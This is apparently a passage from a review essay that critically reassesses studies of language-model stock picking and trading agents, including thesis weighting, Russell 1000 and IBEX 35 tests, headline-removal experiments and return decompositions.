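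Here t is the embedding of the thesis, a₁ to a₄ are the embeddings of the news, fundamentals, dynamics and macroeconomic analyses, and w₁ to w₄ are their weights. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the thesis embedding and the weighted mix of the analysis embeddings. The researchers then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

In an invented example with two agents and embeddings of only two numbers, the news analysis is (1, 0), the fundamentals analysis is (0.6, 0.8) and the thesis is (0.7, 0.6). The thesis is exactly 0.25 × news + 0.75 × fundamentals, so those are the two weights. Cosine similarity, a simpler measure, gives 0.76 for news and 0.98 for fundamentals, which makes news look almost as important as fundamentals. News scores well partly because the two analyses resemble each other, and fitting both weights at once corrects for that overlap.

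This improves on the 2024 paper, which compared each analysis with the final explanation separately and found news the most similar (0.92) and macroeconomics the least (0.80). In the 2026 data, the best mix of the four analyses had an average cosine similarity of 0.944 with the S&P 500 theses. A high similarity is expected because the synthesis agent writes the thesis from those analyses.

The weights measure how closely the thesis resembles each analysis, not whether the analysis was bullish or correct. Suppose the fundamentals agent writes that a company's debts are growing dangerously, and the synthesis agent repeats this at length and recommends selling. The fundamentals analysis would get a high weight, but it would get an equally high weight if the agent had written that profits were strong and the thesis had repeated that. Resemblance also doesn't show what caused the recommendation,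 because the synthesis agent might summarise one analysis at length and base its recommendation on a single sentence from another.

The researchers nevertheless tested whether the weights predict returns among the buys and strong buys:

| Signal | S&P 500, pooled IC | S&P 500, date-level IC (t) | S&P 100, pooled IC | S&P 100, date-level IC (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News weight | +0.004 | −0.035 (−1.42) | +0.016 | +0.047 (1.12) |
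| Fundamentals weight | +0.052 | +0.012 (0.40) | −0.025 | −0.062 (−1.29) |
| Dynamics weight | −0.069 | +0.019 (0.59) | −0.040 | −0.035 (−0.89) |
| Macroeconomic weight | +0.030 | +0.016 (0.49) | +0.079 | +0.033 (0.82) |
| Score | +0.006 | +0.051 (2.13) | +0.013 | +0.018 (0.48) |

Three of the agents' pooled ICs have p-values below 0.05: fundamentals and dynamics on the S&P 500 stocks, and macroeconomics on the S&P 100 stocks. None of the eight date-level ICs has a p-value near 0.05, and the signs for news and fundamentals differ between the two groups of stocks. Despite their caution about pooled ICs, Fatouros and Metaxas argue that the weights hold finer information than the label, because the pooled IC for fundamentals is about nine times the score's. But at the date level, the score's IC is about four times that of fundamentals.

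### Do the agents rotate with the market?

Fatouros and Metaxas interpret these results as adaptation, with the synthesis agent drawing on whichever specialist suits current conditions, so that no single agent explains the system's success. Their main evidence is a timeline showing which agent's weight had the highest IC on each of the 19 S&P 500 dates. The macroeconomic agent led on six dates, the dynamics and fundamentals agents on five each, and the news agent on three.

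Four worthless signals would produce much the same timeline, since each would lead on 4.75 dates on average. The researchers ran a permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance would produce, and got a p-value of 0.36 for the pattern of leading agents across sectors and months. They interpret this as confirming that no agent consistently dominates. But the result is also what we would expect if the leader each month were random, so it doesn't support the idea that the agents rotate for a reason.

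They also match the six macroeconomic dates to events such as the first US interest-rate cut in September 2024, the presidential election that November and the tariff announcement of April 2025. With so many economic events in these 19 months, almost any six dates would have had a plausible match. The theses of 7 March 2025 are stronger evidence against this explanation, because the macroeconomic agent did not lead on that date even though the following month included the tariff announcement of 2 April and an 11% fall in the universe. The list also matches May 2025 to an escalation of tariffs between the United States and China, although the two countries agreed on 12 May to cut them.

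Fatouros and Metaxas also confuse the macroeconomic weight with its IC. They write that the synthesis agent increased this weight on these six dates, but the timeline shows when stocks with a higher macroeconomic weight earned more than other stocks, which can happen whether the average weight rises or falls. Even in information technology, the sector where the macroeconomic weight was highest, it averaged only 0.093.

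A more direct test of an agent's contribution is to remove its analysis, rerun the system on the same dates, and compare the labels and their returns. Fatouros and colleagues did the first half of this in 2025, for company filings and call transcripts.

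## What have other forecasts recorded in advance shown?

In several other tests, language models picked stocks that beat the market even though the outcomes came after the picks, or at least after the model's training cutoff. Researchers disagree about whether skill explains this. When the models could choose freely among US stocks, they mostly picked large technology companies, and most of the tests took place while those shares were rising.

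### Twenty stocks out of a thousand

For *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu had a leading US model score every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, on each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026. They used the model's public chat page with web search on and let it find its own material. The queries ran between one day's market close and the next day's open. The model scored each stock from −5 to 5 for each of six horizons, ranging from one day to one year. The researchers bought the 20 stocks with the highest one-day scores at the open, weighted them by company size, and updated the list at the next open.

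The portfolio gained about 50% in nine months, against 26% for the index. The paper gives two different sets of alphas, one in its text and one in its regression tables:

| Portfolio | Daily alpha in the text (t) | Daily alpha in the tables (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10, one-day score | 18.8 basis points (2.21) | 34.9 basis points (2.69) |
| Top 20, one-day score | 18.4 (2.46) | 33.4 (2.96) |
| Top 50, one-day score | 15.8 (2.34) | 26.0 (2.41) |
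| Top 100, one-day score | 11.8 (2.00) | 20.0 (2.37) |
| Top 20, one-month score | 17 (2.20) | 23.1 (2.25) |
| Bottom 20, one-day score | Not significant | −12.9 (−1.02) |

The figures in the text fit the 50% total return better than those in the tables do. The average daily return in the tables would compound to at least 75% over the 158 days they cover.

In both versions the effect is concentrated among the highest-ranked stocks. When Chen and Pu split the ranking into 50 groups of about 20 stocks, alpha was close to zero by ranks 80 to 120 and showed no pattern below that. So the top 20 could do well even though the correlation between score and next-day return was about zero across all stocks.

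Even the top 20's result may come mostly from a few very large companies. All the reported portfolios are weighted by size, so a company worth $5 trillion gets about 330 times the weight of one worth $15.2 billion, the sample median. Broadcom was in the daily top 20 on 63% of dates, Nvidia on 61% and Microsoft on 54%. The same companies would dominate the top 100, so that portfolio's alpha is weak evidence about the other 80 or so stocks. An equal-weighted version would show how much the smaller picks contributed.

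The alpha of 18.4 basis points is also probably too high. The total returns imply that the portfolio beat the index by only about 10 basis points a day. Alpha is larger because the regression gives the portfolio a market loading of about 0.3, which Chen and Pu attribute to the model picking defensive stocks. That explanation is hard to believe because the portfolio is heavy in Broadcom and Nvidia. In a regression on the market alone, the top 100 and the bottom 100 stocks both have loadings of only about 0.4, although the size-weighted average of all stocks should be about 1.

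A likely cause is that Chen and Pu measured returns from one open to the next, whereas the standard daily factor returns run from close to close. Such a mismatch lowers the measured loadings. The effect on alpha is large here because the market averaged about 15 basis points a day above cash. If the true market loading were 1.3 and the other loadings stayed the same, the alpha would fall from 18.4 basis points to about 4.

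Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would take less than a tenth of the portfolio's alpha, based on an average gap of 1.63 basis points between buying and selling prices. Costs would be higher at 5 basis points per side, the base rate in Wang's simulation. The portfolio replaced 57.4% of its stocks on an average day, so trading would cost 5.7 basis points a day at that rate.

The one-month scores are the most relevant to monthly theses. The researchers tested them by starting a new top-20 portfolio every day and holding each one for a month. The paper's text reports an alpha of 17 basis points a day, or about 43% a year, but an annualised Sharpe ratio of only 0.49. A return of 43% a year above cash with that ratio would imply annual volatility of nearly 90%, about three times that of the daily top 20. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The test also covers just 137 trading days,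 and its result is hardly separate from the one-day result because the one-month and one-day scores have a correlation of 0.91.

### What did human guidance change?

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, comes closer to the design of a monthly thesis. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on the 35 stocks in Spain's main index, the IBEX 35. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, each platform scored every stock from 0 to 1 for the coming month. The researchers bought the five highest-scoring stocks, shorted the five lowest-scoring, and held both groups until the end of the month.

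They compared three ways of asking:

- **Simple:** the model chose its own method.
- **Structured:** the prompt prescribed 12 measures with fixed weights, including the price-earnings ratio, earnings growth, debt, recent price performance and news sentiment.
- **Supervised:** a person checked the structured scores one by one and had the model correct its mistakes. The paper calls this "chain-of-thought reasoning", a term that usually refers to a model working through a problem step by step on its own.

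The table shows the average monthly return in excess of the index, with the reported t-statistics in brackets:

| Platform | Simple | Structured | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% (−0.59) | 1.5% (1.41) | 3.0% (2.02) |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% (0.45) | 2.4% (1.22) | 2.7% (1.68) |
| Gemini | 0.9% (0.62) | 2.8% (2.89) | 3.0% (3.12) |
| Perplexity | 0.5% (0.26) | 2.3% (3.13) | 3.5% (3.01) |
| Average | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |

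Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that language models can beat the market if people guide and supervise them. The returns are large, but ten months is a very short test. With ten monthly returns, a t-statistic must exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level, and four of the 12 t-statistics do. Those four rely on a Newey-West correction, which is unreliable with so few months. Without it, the t-statistic is the monthly information ratio times √10, and only Gemini's structured and supervised results (2.7 and 2.8) remain above 2.26. Perplexity's supervised result drops from 3.01 to 2.06.

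The biggest improvement came from the structured prompt, but that improvement may have little to do with the models' judgment. The prompt supplied a formula that favours cheap shares, growing companies and recent winners, so the models mostly had to look up figures and combine them. The researchers didn't run the same formula in a spreadsheet, so the study can't show what the language models added. They also didn't adjust for sector or factor exposure. With five stocks on each side of the portfolio, a single bet for or against banks could produce much of the return.

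The models often got the figures wrong. One answer used Amadeus Fire AG's accounts instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, the company in the index. Another gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56, and a third gave every bank 0.85. Some answers treated a low price-earnings ratio as bad news, although in the formula it indicates that the share is cheap. The researchers report fewer errors from later model versions but don't give error rates.

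Correcting such mistakes raised the average excess return by another 0.8 percentage points a month, but the share of stocks the models correctly classified as beating or trailing the index fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. The extra return therefore came from the few stocks at the two ends of the ranking, where luck has the most influence. Reviewers could also keep checking after the first trading day, even though the portfolio's returns counted from that day. They were supposed to use only earlier information, but they could have seen how prices had moved since.

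Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also uploaded each company's regulatory filings from the previous month and averaged the resulting score with the original one. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, this raised the average monthly excess return from about −0.1% to 1.8% with the simple prompt and from 1.9% to 2.7% with the structured one. With supervision, it lowered the return from about 3.3% to 2.9%. DeepSeek did worse with filings because it often failed to read long documents to the end. They left Gemini out because its free version couldn't read attachments when the test began. The filings may have helped most when the models had the least guidance, but with ten months of data these differences could easily be luck.

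### Why do the models pick famous companies?

The simple prompt is the closest to how most people would ask for stock tips. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) studied such requests in the United States in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. Starting in August 2025, they collected daily recommendations from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some prompts asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year, and others asked the model to manage an existing portfolio.

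The portfolios held few assets and were risky. A summary of *AI managed household portfolios* in the Altiorem research library reports that ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 assets and Gemini a median of 4.5 stocks. Semiconductor companies made up an average of 40.9% of the holdings, and the average market loading was 1.6. ThinkAdvisor's *chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of its money in Nvidia throughout and that its portfolio became more concentrated as it traded.

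The recommended companies had an average of 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for the average company in the researchers' database. They were also about 15 times as large, and their share prices had often risen strongly over the previous year. Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main driver of the recommendations, but their evidence is a correlation. Journalists write more about large companies with rising share prices, so it is difficult to tell whether the recommendations depend on the coverage or on whatever attracted it.

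Over six months, the picks beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 percentage points, a statistically significant lead. Against stocks of similar size, valuation and past return, the lead shrank to 0.64 points and was no longer significant. Market exposure alone could account for the original lead. At a market loading of 1.6, a market gain of only 2.9% would add 0.6 × 2.9 = 1.74 points to the lead. The matching doesn't control for industry, so a rally in chip makers could have contributed to the remaining 0.64 points.

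A model can favour much-covered companies even without reading the news. QuantPedia's *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment by Steven Edwards, who had GPT-4o play 100 investors with different philosophies, such as value, growth and contrarian investing. Each named 50 US stocks from memory. Together they named 1,059 different stocks, but the 50 named most often were all in the S&P 500. A single neutral request that didn't describe any investor produced a list with 46 of the same 50 stocks. A random 25 of the personas reproduced about 88% of the list. The personas were therefore mostly repeating one opinion, which Edwards attributes to how often each company appears in the media.

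Investing on that opinion, with the 50 stocks weighted by company size, would have returned 29.5% a year over the 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. The six-factor alpha was about 10% a year (t = 3.27). These results come entirely from a backtest, but it covered only dates after GPT-4o's training cutoff.

The t-statistic is convincing evidence that these 50 companies did better than their factor exposures would predict, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o can choose stocks, because the model produced the list only once. All 561 daily returns, spanning more than two years, measure the result of that one list. Edwards thinks the most likely explanation is a concentrated bet on large technology companies during the AI boom, since the six factors don't include one for technology.

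Some of the preference for such companies appears to be built into the models. *Your AI, Not Your View* found that DeepSeek-V3's preference score was 0.209 higher for technology than for basic materials (p = 0.014). Chen and Pu's model could search the web for every stock, yet it gave its highest average scores over the whole period to Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft.

### Which differences explain the disagreement?

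The four studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Stocks held | Weights | Holding period | Compared with | Lead or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Pu | 20 of about 1,000 | Company size | One day | Six factors | 18.4 basis points a day |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | 5 bought and 5 shorted, of 35 | Equal | One month | Index | 0.35% to 3.04% a month |
| Carlin and colleagues | A median of 4.5 (Gemini) to about 20 (ChatGPT) | The model's choice | Six months | Similar stocks | 0.64% in six months, not significant |
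| Edwards | 50 | Company size | 561 trading days | Six factors | About 10% a year |

The effect of risk adjustment is the easiest to isolate, because Carlin and colleagues report results for the same picks with and without it. Matching removed almost two thirds of the lead. The choice of factors can matter just as much. The trading rule that Zhang tested had an alpha of 4.90% per 20 trading days after adjusting only for the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index, and −0.67% after adjusting for six standard factors. The second figure excludes the most recent calls, so the samples differ. Chen and Pu have daily holdings, so they could use the same matching as Carlin and colleagues and avoid relying on their own doubtful market loadings.

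Chen and Pu formed portfolios of 10 to 100 stocks from the same scores over the same months, so their data can also show how the number of stocks affects alpha. Alpha falls as the portfolio grows, but size weighting makes it hard to tell how quickly. The effect of weighting is easier to measure on a fixed list of stocks, and Edwards tested the same 50 stocks under three weighting schemes.

The effect of horizon is harder to isolate, because Chen and Pu's one-month result is internally inconsistent and the other studies use different stocks and prompts. Dehkordi and colleagues provide some evidence from news. They converted each model's reading of the morning news into a predicted price move, then measured how much of that move took place. For one commercial model, prices had made 59% of the predicted move by that day's close and 36% after 20 trading days. If investors had been slow to absorb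 the news, the share should have risen over the month. However, the model read only short news items, so a thesis that also draws on company accounts might still contain information that takes longer to affect prices.

Some real-time tests don't forecast later returns, so the question of horizon doesn't arise. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* introduces a benchmark for how well AI systems explain a stock's move around an earnings announcement once they have the announcement. A high score would show that a system can identify which news matters, but investors could not trade on its explanations afterwards.

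The test period is the biggest obstacle to interpreting these studies. Carlin and colleagues, Edwards, and Chen and Pu all tested lists full of large technology companies while those companies were doing well, so their data can't show whether a model recognises good companies or always names the same famous ones. The Spanish study is less exposed to this problem, but well-known local companies could also have done well during its ten months.

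Zhang's record of live calls, which runs from February to November 2026, includes a sharp fall. Between 7 October and 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq-100 lost 19.7% and Nvidia 47.1%. Over the whole record, only 1.8% of Claude's calls were sells, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. The next table shows how often each model's calls were right over the following 20 trading days, depending on whether the index had risen or fallen over the previous 20:

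| | After a rise | After a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemini | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Share of all stocks that rose | 53.2% | 61.9% |

Someone who bought at random from Zhang's list of 24 mostly technology stocks would have been right about as often as the models. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.96, so asking all three was hardly better than asking one. Zhang's list is too small to show whether models can rank stocks across a whole market, and the calls don't measure how strongly a model preferred one stock to another. But the result is what we would expect if the models' earlier success came from owning technology shares rather than from choosing among them.

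*PriceSeer* (2026), a live benchmark for predicting US stock prices, also omits this comparison from its main result. It reports an average hit rate above 0.5, but a model could achieve that in a rising market by always predicting a gain.

The decline that Dehkordi and colleagues found in 2026 also appeared in a generative model with an April 2024 cutoff. Its information coefficient (IC) with the day's price move fell from 0.052 to 0.001, but some of the drop may be noise because the sample had only 2,000 news events.

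Chen and Pu have daily scores for about 1,000 companies across every industry, so they could separate stock selection from the technology rally without waiting for another market cycle. If the model is skilled at picking stocks, the highest-scoring chip makers should earn higher returns than other chip makers of similar size, and the same should hold for banks, retailers and drug companies.

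## Do trading agents gain from what they read?

A simple way to test whether a trading agent profits from what it reads is to run it again without the text. If headlines contain information about future returns and the agent uses it, the agent should earn less without them. Wang ran this experiment in November 2026, as part of a larger test of language-model agents on US stocks, and found no measurable drop in profit.

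### What the agents earned

Wang gave six models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 56 of the largest US companies. The test covered three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026 up to 11 November. After every fifth trading day, each model received a description of the market, a list of its holdings, and price indicators for each stock. It also received a news score, based on a list of positive and negative words, and up to three headlines per stock from the last 72 hours. Each model could hold up to ten stocks or keep cash, but could not sell short.

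Of the 91 runs, 48 hid the companies' names and the dates. These are the average returns of those 48 runs, with some simple alternatives:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
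| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| All 56 stocks, equal weights | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

All six models did much better than the index fund in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash. Holding cash cost them money in the other two periods. In 2020 they also moved in and out of the market at bad times. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

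Wang then regressed each run's daily returns on four factors: the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum. None of the 91 alphas was significant, although luck alone would produce four or five significant ones if the runs were independent. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval is probably too narrow, because all the runs cover the same three periods.

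In the median run, factor exposures made up 78% of the return. This share counts each part by its size, whether it was a gain or a loss. For example, a hypothetical run that gained 6 points from the market, lost 1 from growth stocks and lost 2 from alpha would have a share of (6 + 1) / (6 + 1 + 2), or 78%, even though its negative alpha cancelled a large part of its gains.

The agents' individual trades support the same conclusion. Twenty trading days after each of their 9,101 purchases and sales, the stocks they bought had beaten the S&P 500 fund by an average of 1.01%, and the stocks they sold had beaten it by 0.94%. Survivorship bias in the list raised both figures. An equal-weighted portfolio of all 56 stocks beat the fund by roughly 0.8 points per 20 trading days over the three periods, so the stocks the agents bought and those they sold both did only slightly better than the list's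 average.

Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The runs' average percentile rank among these random choices was 54, compared with 50 for an agent without skill.

### Removing the headlines and swapping them

For the news experiment, Wang reran Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash three times in each period with the headlines and news scores removed. In a second version, each stock with news received another company's news, with the company names changed to match the stock. The swap is a useful control because removing the headlines also shortens the prompt and leaves the model with only numbers. With swapped news, the prompt still contains the usual kind and amount of text, but it is about the wrong company.

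The table compares each version with runs that had the correct headlines. Negative numbers mean the agents did worse, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Headlines | Change in total return | Change in five-day return per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 points (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Swapped | −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 points (−0.05 to +0.38) |

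The correct headlines produced no measurable benefit, and the decisions were, if anything, slightly better without them. But the intervals for total return are wide, so this test could easily have missed a benefit of three percentage points a year, which would matter to most fund managers.

The agents used the news. In the runs with correct headlines, they gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Wang also found that all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock with a higher news score. The agents were most likely to buy stocks with good news about earnings or company forecasts. They bought 7.9% of these when they didn't already own them, compared with 3.3% of stocks with other good news and 1.6% of the rest.

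The news score had an IC of 0.004 with returns over the next five days (t = 0.28). This implies a standard error of about 0.014, so the true IC could be from about −0.02 to 0.03. An IC of 0.03 would be valuable. The news may therefore have contained a signal that was too weak to detect in these three periods.

Removing the headlines made so little difference partly because prices had already reacted to the news. When a stock the agents owned had a bad headline, they sold it 31.4% of the time. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold such stocks 31.2% of the time, presumably because they could see from the price indicators that the price had fallen.

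The agents also traded late, at the next open, which was often many hours after a headline appeared. Using intraday prices for the ten companies with the most earnings and forecast news in 2026, Wang found that the stock moved 0.40% in the direction of such news within about an hour. Trading in that direction from then until the next day's close would have earned another 0.41% after costs (t = 1.1). Wang concludes that the move left after an hour is too small to measure, but "too noisy" would be more accurate, since the estimate is as large as the one for the first hour.

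News might still help an agent avoid losses. Without headlines, the agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger on average (0.2 to 1.5). With swapped headlines, it was 0.6 points larger (−0.4 to 1.4). Because the second interval includes zero, Wang concludes that the content of the headlines did not affect risk. The estimates don't really support that, because if content matters, swapped news should be about as bad as no news, and 0.6 is close to 0.8. However, the worst five-day loss was the only one of seven risk measures that changed significantly when the headlines were removed, so that change could be luck.

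### Would more analysis have helped?

These results apply most directly to agents like the ones Wang built. The stocks were all very large, and Lopez-Lira and Tang found that prices absorb news more slowly in small companies. The models were small or mid-sized rather than the strongest available. They read headlines but not company accounts or full articles, and answered in a single step. They reconsidered their portfolios every week, which may be too late to use news that matters for a day, and too soon to act on an argument that takes months to be proved right or wrong.

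*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, a companion study by the same author, addresses one of these limits by giving the agents more reasoning steps and more data. In its first test, five models decided whether to buy or short a stock shortly before each of 598 earnings announcements. The simplest agent read recent headlines and answered at once. A longer version first summarized what investors expected, then worked out what the results of similar companies implied, and then decided. Further versions added data on short selling and share sales by company insiders.

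In the second test, the agents looked at 409 cases in which a stock had fallen at least 3% on bad news. In the longer version, they described the event, judged whether it changed the company's earnings over the next few years, estimated how large a fall it justified, and compared that with the actual fall. This resembles the reasoning in an investment thesis much more than a quick reaction to a headline does.

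The extra steps and inputs made little difference in either test. Before earnings announcements, the agents mostly bought, and none reliably beat buying before every announcement. That strategy earned 0.18% per announcement after costs, almost all of it in 2020. A logistic regression on the same numbers had a higher alpha than the multi-step agent in every comparison. After bad news, an agent based on Gemini judged nearly every fall to be an overreaction and bought 96% of the stocks. No agent's selection beat buying all the stocks.

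The agents seem to have been able to produce plausible reasoning for each case but not to tell the cases apart. An agent that finds an overreaction 96% of the time gives its user almost no information about which stocks to buy, however careful its reasoning. The same would be true of a thesis-writing system that recommended nearly every stock it covered.

### Agents that see only prices

Zhu and colleagues tested trading agents that had no news, filings or company accounts to read. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, covers the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten leading models received only price and trading-volume data, with names and dates hidden, and could use tools to screen and compare stocks.

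In their split of each agent's return, the market part is the return that all stocks shared, the style part comes from leaning toward groups such as recent winners or volatile stocks, and the selection part is whatever is left. The parts are in percentage points:

| Agent | Total return | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
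| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

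The index gained 36.9%, and five of the ten agents beat it. Qwen's large lead over the index came entirely from its style exposures and from a market part that was larger than the index's return. Its selection part was slightly negative. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection part, and it was barely above zero.

The parts don't add up to the total returns. Each total is the median of several runs, compounded over time, while the parts are averages over the runs and appear to be sums of daily contributions. This difference explains most of the gaps, but not GPT-5.5's. If a run gains 61%, its daily returns must add up to at least 48 points, and GPT-5.5's three parts add up to only 36.9. Either its runs differed a lot or the split misses some of its return.

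Zhu and colleagues report no standard errors for the selection part. If it typically varied by 15 points a year, the standard error over the whole test would be about 22 points. The figures between −15 and 0 would then be indistinguishable from zero, while those of GLM and Kimi would be too low to attribute to chance. The four agents with the worst selection also traded by far the most. GLM's yearly purchases and sales totaled about 100 times the value of its portfolio. At the benchmark's fees, that much trading would cost about 10 points a year.

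Conventional machine-learning models did better with the same kind of data. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 of them on earlier years, and 14 beat the index. They don't report how much of these models' returns came from style exposure, so it may explain their lead too. The trained models tended to pick stocks with steadier prices, while the language models tended to pick volatile ones that had recently moved.

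The language models sometimes justified their trades with information they didn't have. With the tickers hidden, Step-3.5-Flash justified buying one stock partly by saying its "current valuation is reasonable", although it had no data from which to work out a valuation. A model can write such a sentence without seeing a company's accounts, so the same sentence in a full investment thesis is not evidence that the accounts influenced the recommendation.

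### A positive result for masked news

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its system, BlindTrade, four agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash score S&P 500 stocks every day, with company and product names replaced by codes. One agent reads up to five headlines per stock, and the others analyse momentum, risk, and signs that a price has moved too far. The test compares scores from January 2020 to August 2025 with returns over the next 21 trading days (about a month).

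| Agent | IC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| Risk | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| Momentum | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Reversal | 0.000 | 0.97 |

In 2025 alone, the risk agent's IC was 0.0515, with a p-value below 0.0001. That is a high IC for monthly returns, so it matters a lot whether the p-values are right.

Jeon and Lee don't explain how they calculated their p-values, but we can work backwards from them to the standard errors. The news agent's p-value of 0.0003 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.6, which implies a standard error of 0.0017. The same calculation gives 0.0028 for the risk agent. If they had pooled all the stock-date pairs, the standard error would be about the same for every agent. The difference suggests that they computed an IC for each day and treated the days as independent.

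That method accounts for stocks that move together on the same date, but not for overlapping returns. As with daily theses, the overlap makes the t-statistics about 4.6 times too large if the scores change slowly. The risk agent uses slow-moving figures such as a stock's sensitivity to the market, so its t-statistic should probably be around 0.8 instead of 3.9. News scores may change faster, so the error may be smaller for the news agent, but its result would no longer be significant if its t-statistic were even 1.9 times too large.

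The 2025 result has the same problem, but worse, because seven months contain only about seven separate 21-day periods. If the IC varied as much in 2025 as the full-sample p-value implies, an IC of 0.0515 over seven periods would have a t-statistic of about 1.3.

The risk agent's result is also hard to attribute to skill. Its score runs from 0 for safe to 1 for dangerous. If the IC uses the score in that form, a positive IC means that the stocks the agent rated more dangerous tended to earn more afterward. Stocks that react strongly to the market often lead when prices recover from a crash, as they did in the spring of 2025, so the result could reflect ordinary market exposure. The agent doesn't read company news in any case.

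A neural network and a trading policy, both trained on past returns, turn the agents' output into a portfolio of 20 stocks. From January to August 2025, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, against 0.64 for an S&P 500 fund. Without the language models' output, the ratio was still 1.14, so most of the lead came from price indicators and the trained network and policy. In a longer test with different settings, the complete system had a ratio of only 0.34 in 2024, against 1.70 for the fund. Jeon and Lee attribute this to a weakness in steadily rising markets. With one bad year and seven good months, the good months are just as likely to have been luck.

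### What a correction layer adds

*RICE-ALPHA* (Liu, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. Its system scores the companies in the Nasdaq-100 and Hong Kong's Hang Seng index every day, and the paper compares these scores with returns over the next five trading days. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the mean IC was 0.036 in the United States (t = 4.2) and 0.040 in Hong Kong (t = 3.1). Unlike BlindTrade's, these t-statistics account for the overlap between return periods.

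Four agents first analyse news, prices, company accounts and the economy, and the program merges their views into a base score. Then a separate layer corrects the score using statistics about what happened after similar news in the past:

1. A language model sorts each news event into a type and a direction, such as "legal, negative".
2. The program counts how often one type of event followed another at the same company within 20 trading days, and records the returns that went with each sequence.
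3. It gives more weight to sequences with many past cases and a consistent link to returns. A sequence with ten cases on four dates gets at most a quarter of the full weight.
4. When a company has a new event of the first type, the program moves its score up or down according to those past returns.

Suppose that 38 of 98 negative legal stories in the records came before a cut in the company's forecasts. To avoid extreme rates in small samples, the program adds one to the 38 and two to the 98, which gives 39/100, or 39%. If only 13% of all events came before such a cut, a cut was three times as likely after a negative legal story as after events in general. If stocks did badly in these cases, the program gives a lower score to the next company with a negative legal story.

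Before adding the correction, the program removes whatever part of it the base score and the price analysis already contain, much as a researcher does when calculating an incremental IC. Liu and colleagues then measured what each part contributed in the US test:

| Version | IC | ICIR |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| With a memory of each company's earlier events | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| With the event statistics as well | 0.029 | 0.24 |
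| Complete system | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Momentum alone, for comparison | 0.032 | 0.13 |

The agents' own judgment accounts for only a quarter of the final IC, and the t-statistic for that part is only about 1.5 even without a correction for overlapping returns. The rest appears once the system can use its memory, which also contains past cases and their returns.

The correction layer still depends on text, because a language model has to recognise the events before the program can count them. If the result holds up, news did contain information about returns over the next week, but the language models could not judge its direction or importance well on their own. Lv's study of brokerage reports also used statistics on past returns to make that judgment. This is encouraging for developers who can build such a layer, but it offers little support for a system that acts directly on the opinion in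 a thesis.

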